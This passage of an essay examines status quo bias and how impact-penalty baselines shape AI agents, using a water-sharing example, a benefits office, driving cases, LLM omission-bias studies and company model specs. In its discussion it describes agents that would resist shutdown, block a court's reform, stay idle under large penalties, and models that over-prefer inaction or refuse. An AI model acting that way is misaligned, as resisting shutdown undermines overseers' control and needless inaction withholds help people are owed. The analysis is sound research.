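For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in business schools. In one question, students chose among four ways to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, they inherited money that was not yet invested, and 32% chose municipal bonds. In the other versions, much of the money was already in one of the four investments, and students could leave it there or move it at almost no cost. The share choosing municipal bonds rose to 47% when the money was already in those bonds and fell to 21% when it was in another investment.

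The groups answering each version were small, but the same pattern appeared in most of the questions. Of 66 options, 46 were most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

S = 0.17 + 0.83 N and A = 0.83 N

N is the share of students who choose an option in the neutral version, S is the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and A is the share who choose it when another option is the status quo. If two options would each attract half the students in the neutral version, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59% and lowers the other's to about 41%.

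Another question closely resembles the case of the two farmers. The students played a water commissioner who had to divide 450,000 acre-feet of reserve water during a drought. A town wanted 260,000 and the local farmers wanted over 350,000. Versions of the question differed only in how the previous commissioner had divided the water in the last drought.

| Previous commissioner gave the town | Students gave the town, on average |
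|---|---|
| 100,000 acre-feet | 153,000 |
| 200,000 acre-feet | 183,000 |
| 300,000 acre-feet | 200,000 |

The town and the farmers had the same needs in every version, but the earlier decision moved the average by up to 47,000 acre-feet. The students could reasonably have taken the earlier division as a sign of what had worked, so the shift doesn't prove that they made a mistake.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the pattern in real decisions. Among Harvard employees aged 32 to 41, 12% of those who had recently enrolled in a health plan chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Some of those who had enrolled earlier may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

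*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with unreliable but cheaper service. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's service. If farmer B said that 1 unit of water was enough, that might likewise be only weak evidence that B would have chosen it.

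In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 questions, though not the one about water, in two online experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They published their plans before collecting data, and found the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest this is because a new colour costs nothing and involves no uncertainty, whereas people may have imagined hidden costs in the other decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tested this explanation by rewording some questions to play down such costs, and the answers hardly changed. The bias is therefore fairly well established, but it's less clear how much of it is a mistake and how much is ordinary caution.

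### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord use the term "status quo bias" only for a mistaken preference for the status quo, and propose a test for detecting it. Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect its overall consequences to be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent instead. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is better than anything a little higher or lower.

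Such a level is called a local optimum. Human intelligence could have been at many levels, and only a few of them could be local optima, so it would be surprising if the actual level were one. The critics therefore need to explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they prefer it only because it is the present level.

The test shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord describe several ways to meet it. One is to show that the trouble of changing would outweigh the benefit. The metric system is better than the American one, for example, but switching might not be worth the trouble. Another is to show that a change risks large losses for small gains. Showing only that the results are uncertain is not enough, because they could also be better than expected.

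A third way relies on the view that people have obligations only to those who exist already or will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people, however good their lives would be. Bostrom and Ord reply that the treatment could also benefit people who are already alive.

They then propose a double reversal test, which takes these explanations into account. Suppose a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a new gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years after everyone has received it, the poison is about to disappear, which will make them more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Should they add more poison to the water to stay as they are?

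Almost everyone would refuse to add the poison. Refusing has the same result as using the therapy when there was never any poison, so anyone who would refuse has a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good from the start. Drawbacks and risks don't change this conclusion, because people already considered them when deciding not to add the poison.

The double test uses "status quo" in two senses. When the poison arrives, keeping the status quo means keeping intelligence at its present level, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. When the poison leaves, keeping the status quo means letting things happen without intervening, which corresponds to the inaction baselines.

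### Testing the farmers' shares

Suppose no reform is coming and the split is (9, 1), with 9 units for A and 1 for B. Under the absolute difference, moving a unit either way incurs a penalty of 2. The penalty is therefore lowest at the present split, but that doesn't explain why 1 unit would be the best share for B.

If the designers had switched the agent on after a reform to (6, 4), the penalty would have been lowest there. The penalty creates a local optimum wherever the designers put the baseline, so any reason for preferring that split has to come from them. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that someone who opposes both more and less redistribution should explain why the present amount is the best one.

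The disruption caused by change may be part of the answer, because A might have to replant some fields. But A would replant only once, and B would have the extra water every year. Only the stepwise inaction baseline penalises the change once, while the other two keep penalising the new split for as long as it lasts. Even the stepwise penalty would be the same if A had nothing to replant.

Risk is a good reason not to lower B's share of the water, because B's crop would die without the last unit. The same reason doesn't apply to raising B's share, so risk can't justify equal penalties for raising and lowering it. The argument about obligations to particular people doesn't justify them either, since B already exists and would benefit from more water.

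Someone who defended an even split could pass the test more easily, by arguing that equality is valuable and that moving water in either direction from (5, 5) would reduce it. Bostrom and Ord mention a similar case, in which a person has average welfare and any change to it would make society less equal. This answer works only for people who value equality, but it explains why (5, 5) is special.

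A can also reply that A owns the 9 units and nobody may take them, whatever good it would do. The reversal test doesn't address this reply, because Bostrom and Ord apply the test only to judgments about consequences. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

The double test is also less decisive when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose a landslide is about to shift half a unit of water from B to A, and someone adjusts the gate to keep the split at (9, 1). Years later the debris washes away, and the split will become (8.5, 1.5) unless someone moves the gate back. Deliberately poisoning everyone's water seemed absurd, but here A can reasonably ask to have the gate moved back, and B can as reasonably object.

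An agent that cared only about its penalty would not give the two answers Bostrom and Ord expect, which are to make the first adjustment and then leave it in place. With the starting-state baseline, it would adjust the gate both times to keep the split at (9, 1). With either inaction baseline, it would not make the first adjustment, so the landslide would reduce B's share. People can switch between the two meanings of "status quo" without noticing, whereas an agent with a fixed baseline applies the same one throughout, though this consistency doesn't make the baseline a good one.

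Bostrom and Ord note that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience of changing it. The case of the farmers suggests another explanation, that economic changes often have losers who can give reasons for opposing them.

### Cohen and Nebel on keeping what has value

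G. A. Cohen, the egalitarian philosopher who criticised Nozick's account of property, gives a different reason for favouring what exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. Either way, a more valuable replacement doesn't fully make up for the loss. He also considers the idea that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

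Suppose a museum could destroy an old painting and use the materials to make a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would approve. Cohen would say that the existing painting gives people a reason to keep it, although other reasons could outweigh this one.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's idea to argue that preferring the status quo can be fully rational. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish the first ones had lived. Nebel thinks valuing something can be like loving someone in this respect.

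Nebel also argues that many economists can't consistently call status quo bias irrational. They usually hold that people's reasons depend on their own preferences, and that there is no further standard for what is worth preferring. On that view, a preference for the status quo could be irrational if better information would remove it, but people often show the bias even when they know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Economists might instead call the preference arbitrary. Nebel replies that this seems to mean that nothing about the status quo makes it worth preferring, a judgment they can't make on their own theory.

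This gives opponents of enhancement a partial answer to the reversal test. They can say that both raising and lowering human intelligence would damage existing ways of life worth keeping. Nebel calls the answer partial because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh that damage.

Neither argument gives much support to a particular distribution of water. One unit of water is as good as another, so nothing irreplaceable is lost when a unit goes to B instead of A. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion, and grants that many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British already drive on the left. If the genie offered to change the farmers' shares without disruption, A would still have a reason to refuse, but it would be that A loses water rather than that an existing arrangement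 ends.

Cohen's argument can protect a distribution indirectly. Suppose A's family has kept a set of rice terraces for two centuries, and the terraces need 7 units of water a day. The argument gives a reason not to reduce A's share below 7, but not to keep it at 9. If B has an old orchard that is dying for lack of water, the same argument supports giving B more. Under an inaction baseline, an AI would incur no penalty for letting the orchard die, so the baseline doesn't reliably protect what Cohen wants to keep.

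Cohen saw no conflict between this conservatism and egalitarian views about justice, because the conservatism applies only to things that have value, and Cohen did not think injustice had any value to conserve. Nebel likewise says that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice or harm, and that the argument does not support keeping it in those cases. So Cohen's argument gives no reason to keep the (9, 1) split if it is unjust, and if it is just, that is already a reason to keep it.

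A designer would also have to choose a number for how much weight to give existing value. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a blog post about an early draft, quotes Cohen declining to say how far people should act on this conservative truth when it conflicts with others.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers an account that might apply more directly to shares of water. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful. If A is attached to having 9 units, losing some would hurt A beyond the damage to the crops. But that pain is only one harm to weigh against B's need for water. The account also gives no reason to penalise the agent for giving B a newly found unit, because A would lose nothing.

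A standard impact penalty doesn't capture Cohen's view very well either. Suppose a robot breaks a vase that was a family heirloom and replaces it with an identical one. If the state description records only "one whole vase on the table", it is the same as before, and relative reachability would register no lasting loss. The absolute difference also penalises improvements, which Cohen's argument gives no reason to do. A penalty that counts only decreases, combined with a list of irreplaceable things, would be closer to his view.

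### Knowledge that no planner has

Conservatives also argue that a long-lasting custom may solve problems that nobody can now describe, which would be a reason to keep it even if it had no value in itself. Edmund Burke argued in the eighteenth century that each person's reason is limited, and that people do better to draw on what generations have learned. Friedrich Hayek later argued that customs and prices use knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect.

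In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen makes the related argument against Bostrom and Ord that emotional inclinations such as the preference for the status quo probably have some lasting adaptive value, even when people can't explain them. If so, failing to explain why the present is best is weaker evidence of bias than Bostrom and Ord assume in their reversal test.

The two farmers may have inherited useful knowledge. Perhaps they always clear the channel in March because their grandparents found that silt cleared in April washed onto the seedlings. An agent that changed the date to save effort could ruin both crops. There might even be a good reason for the unequal shares, for example if B's field is low and floods when it gets more than 2 units.

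But the argument depends on how people correct their mistakes. If the farmers clear the channel in the wrong month, both lose crops and both have a reason to choose another date. If B gets too little water, only B suffers, and B can't move the gate, so the age of the split doesn't show that anyone found it good. Inherited knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to keep practices that everyone depends on than to keep a division that one side controls.

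Bostrom and Ord raise similar doubts about the claim that evolution has already given people the best level of intelligence. Conditions have changed since early humans evolved, some better alternatives may never have arisen, and natural selection favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make life go well. A split of water could likewise be out of date. It may have suited the farmers' grandparents, when B's household was smaller.

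The argument also doesn't clearly favour the starting-state baseline. Courts and their procedures are inherited too, and Hayek admired law that judges had developed case by case. Someone who trusts inherited institutions therefore has a reason to let the court's reform go ahead, as an agent with an inaction baseline would. An agent that blocked the reform to preserve the existing division would be overriding an inherited procedure for changing it.

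People can doubt that planners know enough and still disapprove of the present. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, starts from the view that existing institutions are unjust and need reform, and asks how anyone could tell which changes would make them more just. A designer could share this view and this doubt, and still not want an AI agent to decide how much water each farmer should get.

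### Doubt about the agent or approval of the present

This gives designers their best answer to the reversal test. They may penalise changes to B's share equally in both directions because they don't trust the agent to find a better share, not because they think 1 unit is the right one. If they can't tell whether the agent's changes will be improvements, they have a reason to discourage both increases and decreases.

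One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the designers would keep the penalty for an agent they knew to be right. Suppose that moving the split from (9, 1) to (6, 4) would be worth 10 points if the agent is right that this is better, and would do 40 points of damage if it is wrong. If p is the chance that it is right, the expected result is

10p − 40(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 the expected result is −10, so the agent should leave the gate alone. The expected result is positive above p = 0.8, and at p = 1 there is no risk of error. A penalty based only on uncertainty would then be zero, so a fixed penalty of 6 would need some other justification.

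Turner and colleagues defend the penalty mainly on the ground that people need time to correct a faulty reward. That defence would not apply to an agent known to be right. The argument that the present state shows what people want wouldn't apply either, because the agent would already know what they want. Both arguments therefore depend on doubt about the agent. Buchanan would require the people affected to agree even if the agent were known to be right.

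Cohen's case depends on what the agent is right about. If the agent knows only how much welfare each outcome would produce, Cohen would want an extra rule to protect particular valuable things. An agent that also knows how much those things matter will already take them into account and won't need the rule.

Designers who would keep the penalty because a machine has no authority to redistribute aren't approving of the present distribution either. Their motive can be distinguished from approval by considering an agent that is known to be right and has a court order to change the distribution. A designer who would still penalise the agent for obeying must think that the existing distribution itself has some claim to remain.

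Nobody is likely to have an agent known to be right about everything, so a more practical question is whether the designers would reduce the penalty as the agent built up a good record. Overman and Bayati's method does something like this by lowering the weight on the penalty after each harmless step. In the standard formula, the weight β stays the same however well the agent has done, unless the designers change it.

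The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to block the court's reform, so doubt about the agent counts against that baseline, just as the agent's lack of authority does. An inaction baseline is a more sensible way to express that doubt.

Even then, doubt doesn't justify a penalty of just any size. Bostrom and Ord's point about risk applies here too, because caution is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is likely to exceed the good it prevents. If the agent controls one gate that anyone can reset the next morning, a mistake may lose someone a day's water. If it controls a thousand gates and farmers plant according to its decisions, a mistake could ruin a whole harvest. The same β would be too high in the first case or too low in the second. And while the designers wait to learn whether they can trust the agent, B still gets 1 unit of water a day.

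## Whether doing nothing is neutral

If B's crop fails while the designers wait, the agent at the gate will have taken nothing from B, only left the gate where it was. An agent that has done nothing all along incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline, whatever happens to B. Many people judge human conduct similarly, treating causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. They disagree about whether it matters in itself, and about whether some kinds of inaction count as doing harm or allowing it.

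### Killing and letting die

A case from the philosopher Philippa Foot supports the distinction. A driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning and passes one person who also needs rescuing. If the driver stops, the five will die. Most people think the driver may go on. In a second version, the one person is stuck on the road, and the driver can reach the five only by running that person over. Most people think the driver must not do this, even though one person dies and five live in both versions.

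James Rachels gave the best-known argument against the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, his cousin slips, hits his head and slides under the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back under if necessary. Jones only let his cousin die, but hardly anyone thinks he behaved better than Smith. Rachels concluded that the distinction doesn't matter in itself.

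Defenders of the distinction can reply that it may matter in some cases but not others. Foot's driver could have saved the one person only by abandoning five, whereas Jones only had to reach into the bath to save the boy. Most people who accept the distinction also think that someone who can save a life with almost no sacrifice must do so. An inaction baseline therefore goes further than the moral view it resembles. It never penalizes standing by, however easy the rescue, and it penalizes pulling the boy out if the penalty counts absolute differences.

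### Who is responsible for a death the agent did not cause

The reader who questioned Krakovna in 2020, in the comments on her post, also wondered whether a penalty could treat defaults that involve a death differently from those that don't. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't make such judgments. In her view, doing nothing is like never having been deployed, and if someone dies in a world without the agent, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. She suspected that the word "killing" explained part of the reader's intuition, because it already implies responsibility.

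This is a reasonable answer for a robot that mops floors. Nobody bought the robot to look after a neighbour who has a heart attack, and other people can help as well as they could before. But the answer assumes that the agent had no duty to help and hasn't displaced anyone who would have helped. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown isn't excused because the swimmer would also have drowned on an empty beach. The lifeguard had agreed to watch the water, and otherwise the beach would probably have hired someone else.

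An idle lifeguard can be worse than no lifeguard. Krakovna's comparison doesn't distinguish between an idle agent and an absent one, and the difference grows when an agent takes over somebody's job.

A defender can fairly say that responsibility then lies with the company that put the agent there, which should have written the duty into the task reward. But designers add an impact penalty because they expect the task reward to leave things out. If they forget a duty to rescue someone, an inaction baseline won't supply it.

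### A car that is already moving

Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably cause a crash if it does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially unsuitable here because it is calculated at every step as if the agent stopped controlling the car. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start is safe if the agent began in a parking space, but if it took over from a human at full speed, the baseline is a crash, even though the human would have kept driving if there had been no agent.

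The task reward would normally still favour arriving safely, so the agent wouldn't necessarily crash. But the penalty would no longer discourage a crash, and a penalty based on absolute differences in people's welfare would count the passengers' survival as impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest measuring impact against a policy that experts know is safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Such policies take time to design and aren't always feasible, and the survey describes the problem as unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

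In Krakovna's red-light example, a car will hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes, so doing nothing can kill even though the agent has taken no earlier action. The stepwise baseline uses forecasts, while the inaction baseline compares only the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing.

| Baseline and conduct | Penalty on accelerating | Penalty at the light | Total |
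|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, runs the light | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stepwise, brakes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Inaction since the start, runs the light | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inaction since the start, brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, braking doubles the total penalty. By the time the agent reaches the light, the death is the default outcome, so preventing it counts as a new deviation. The agent therefore stays parked if the trip is worth less than 100 points, and drives off and runs the light if it is worth more. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for braking, but the agent would still have no reason to brake.

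If a driver starts a car and then does nothing as it hits a pedestrian, people would say the driver killed the pedestrian. They apply the distinction between doing and allowing to the driver's whole course of conduct, whereas the stepwise baseline resets at each time step. The inaction baseline gets this case right because it goes back to before the driver started the car.

Stuart Armstrong thought the example also showed that an agent needs to know more about what matters, since killing a pedestrian is terrible but startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian more weight. Others in the thread discussed comparing both options with the present, when the pedestrian is still alive, so that braking would count as a small change and the death as a large one. But Turner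 warned that such an agent would resist shutdown, because being switched off would greatly reduce what it can achieve compared with now.

Inaction can also look better than it is because the world is hard to predict. In traffic, a small manoeuvre can change which cars meet an hour later. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such settings almost any action leads to a very different world from the one after a no-op, and so gets a large penalty. The agent then stays idle, unless the designer lowers the penalty's scaling factor so far that it no longer deters serious harm.

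### An agent in a benefits office

Driving is unusual because a no-op soon hurts the agent's own passengers. In an office, the harm may fall on people the designers never meet. Suppose an agent has replaced the clerks who approved weekly payments to 1,000 households, and a no-op approves nothing. 200 households have no savings, 300 could manage for a month and 500 for three months. If the agent does nothing for a week, all 1,000 households miss a payment, but only the poorest 200 go without food.

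A task reward for making payments would lead the agent to make most of them. Suppose the agent earns 3 points for paying a household whose application is complete, but only 0.5 if it first has to find a missing document. Fifty applications are incomplete, many of them from people without a fixed address. The agent loses 1 point for each household whose payment differs from the baseline. The table compares a no-op baseline with one in which the clerks still work and pay everyone.

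| What the agent does | Score from a no-op baseline | Score from the clerks' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a complete application | 2 | 3 |
| Leaves a complete application unpaid | 0 | −1 |
| Finds the document and pays | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves an incomplete application unpaid | 0 | −1 |

With the no-op baseline, the agent pays 950 households and leaves the other 50 alone. With the clerks' baseline, it pays all 1,000. The first agent isn't biased against people without an address. It does the work that earns more than the penalty, and the hardest cases happen to belong to the people with the least. (Like the farmers' penalties, this one counts what people receive, not what the agent could still do.)

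Moral philosophy doesn't clearly settle whether the agent harms these 50 households or only allows harm. Jeff McMahan discusses a boy who holds back a flood with a finger in a dike. If the boy gets tired and leaves, he allows the flood, but a stranger who pulls the boy's finger out causes it. An office that withholds benefits is like the boy if the payments are help it was free to give, but like the stranger if the money already belongs to the claimants by law. A designer therefore has to decide what the claimants are owed in order to classify the agent's inaction, as with a harm measure that starts from a default.

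Designers could avoid much of the danger by redefining the no-op. If payments continued until somebody stopped them, an idle agent would leave everyone with an income. It would also keep paying people who had moved away or died, and correcting these payments would count as impact. Overpaying may well be the better mistake to risk, since it is easier to reverse than the harm hunger does to a family. But a designer who reasons this way is weighing claimants' interests against taxpayers', and doing nothing is safe only because of how the designer built the system.

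### What people expected the agent to do

In another online discussion, a researcher proposed measuring an agent's impact against what people expected it to do. The idea came from applying a stepwise inaction baseline to human drivers. That baseline compares driving normally with falling unconscious at the wheel, so every other driver has an enormous impact on you by staying awake. If the baseline is what you expected, driving normally has almost no impact and passing out has a large one, which is how most people would describe it.

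Another participant suggested setting the baseline at the start, before any drivers had left their garages. The researcher objected that a person's life, unlike a simulated task, has no obvious starting point. The roads in that baseline would also be empty, so being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour would constantly count as an impact on you.

Expectations are hard to use in a formula because they are subjective, people may struggle to report them, and one person can have conflicting views about what was predictable. The researcher agreed, and had offered the idea mainly to explain what people mean by impact, without a firm view on whether it would make a good penalty.

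A critic could also say that this baseline only moves the distributive judgment into the choice of whose expectations count. Suppose the benefits office has money for one more payment and two eligible claimants. One has a caseworker and is 90% sure of being paid. The other has had several wrongful refusals and puts the chance at 20%. Each claimant's deviation is the gap between the result (1 if paid, 0 if not) and the probability they gave of being paid.

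| Claimant | Deviation if paid | Deviation if not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Expects payment with 90% confidence | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expects payment with 20% confidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Paying the confident claimant gives a total of 0.3, and paying the other gives 1.7. The agent therefore pays the person the office has treated well in the past. Counting only disappointments leads to the same choice, with totals of 0.2 and 0.9. At the water gate, A may expect 9 units because A has always had them, while B expects 4 because of the court's ruling. These expectations conflict, so the designer has to choose between them.

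But many expectations are public, and nearly everyone shares them. Rich and poor drivers alike expect others to stop at red lights. If the law entitles every eligible household to its money on Friday, the designer can rely on the law instead of asking each claimant how likely they think payment is. "Expect" can also mean either to predict something or to have a right to demand it. A tenant may predict that a landlord will ignore a leaking roof and still expect the landlord to mend it in the second sense. The claimant with the 20% estimate has lost faith in the office but hasn't given up their claim to the money.

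The critic is right about cases like the water gate, where people's expectations conflict. The objection is weaker where a job comes with settled public duties, but there the duties determine the baseline, and a designer who relies on them is relying on whoever wrote them. If the rules for benefits exclude people without an address, the agent can meet everyone's expectations by denying those people benefits.

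### Omission bias in language models

Companies don't train today's language models with the penalty formula, so the models' behaviour isn't evidence of how well it works. It can still show whether a preference for inaction arises without the formula, and whether people share that preference. Omission bias is a tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally or more harmful failures to act.

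Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how several language models and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the greatest overall benefit against a moral rule. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were more altruistic than the people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second kind, they usually favoured inaction over action, and did so more strongly than the people.

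A second, preregistered study in that version, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not. A model with this tendency leans towards stopping payments to a claimant under investigation if asked whether an office should keep paying, but towards continuing them if asked whether the office should stop. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, while the people showed neither.

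Of the two biases, only the preference for inaction can be defended, since nobody could justify changing a decision because of the wording. Someone who thinks Foot's driver must not run over the person on the road will regard some preference for inaction as correct, so a stronger preference than most people have isn't necessarily a mistake. People dropped the preference in the naturalistic dilemmas but the models did not, which is the more worrying result for a designer. It suggests that people see doing nothing as safer in some situations than in others, a distinction that a no-op baseline can't make.

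Other research gives reasons for caution about such comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgments could not be upheld. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that models, much like people, departed from the choice with the greatest total benefit in ways that depended on the scenario's framing. Cheung and colleagues also tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently.

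*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that earlier studies had given to people. The models occasionally refused to answer, on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick an option. This makes the answers comparable with people's, but it hides refusal, which is a form of inaction. Outside an experiment, a person who gets a refusal may not ask again, and the model will have left the decision as it was.

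### What companies tell their models about inaction

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells a model to "default to inaction" if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. Most of those rules are prohibitions, so a model that does nothing will usually satisfy both. But doing nothing would violate a rule that required the model to act, such as by keeping a car on the road.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text describes minimising harm as keeping within fixed safety limits and considering the likely consequences of a model's actions. That wording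 covers what a model does but not what it fails to prevent.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of rules to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The change still fits a pattern in impact penalties, where only the principal, not bystanders, can outweigh the protection. If A tells the agent at the gate not to worry about side effects, most of the effects will fall on B, though OpenAI's higher-level rules against serious harm would still apply.

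OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also limits what models should do on their own initiative. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. The company argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. An agent following this approach would have no general mission to save B from eviction. The reason is about who has the authority to decide, so someone could accept it and still think the eviction harmful.

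Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes doing harm from allowing it more openly. It asks the company's model, Claude, to take special responsibility for not causing harm, and places many limits on intervening to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. Its few absolute prohibitions have the same structure. Claude must never help with a biological attack, for example, but it doesn't have to do everything it can to prevent one. It can therefore obey all the prohibitions at once by refusing.

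Anthropic nevertheless denies that refusing is automatically safe in other respects. Failing to help has downsides, and a refusal can itself be dangerous if a model uses it as leverage to get its way. This rejects the idea that inaction is neutral more clearly than OpenAI's rule for conflicts does, although both companies regard refusal as the way to avoid violating the most serious prohibitions. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

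Both companies also rely on refusal to prevent abuses of power. OpenAI's 2025 text rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for eroding participation in civic life, and Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in 2026. Anthropic argues that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or official might. Refusal can obstruct a new seizure of power, but it does nothing about power that somebody already holds.

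Refusing an order isn't always the same as doing nothing. Suppose an AI agent approves each payment a benefits office makes, and a minister orders it to stop paying households in districts that voted for the opposition. To refuse the order, the agent has to keep approving those payments. If it does nothing, the payments stop, as the minister wanted.
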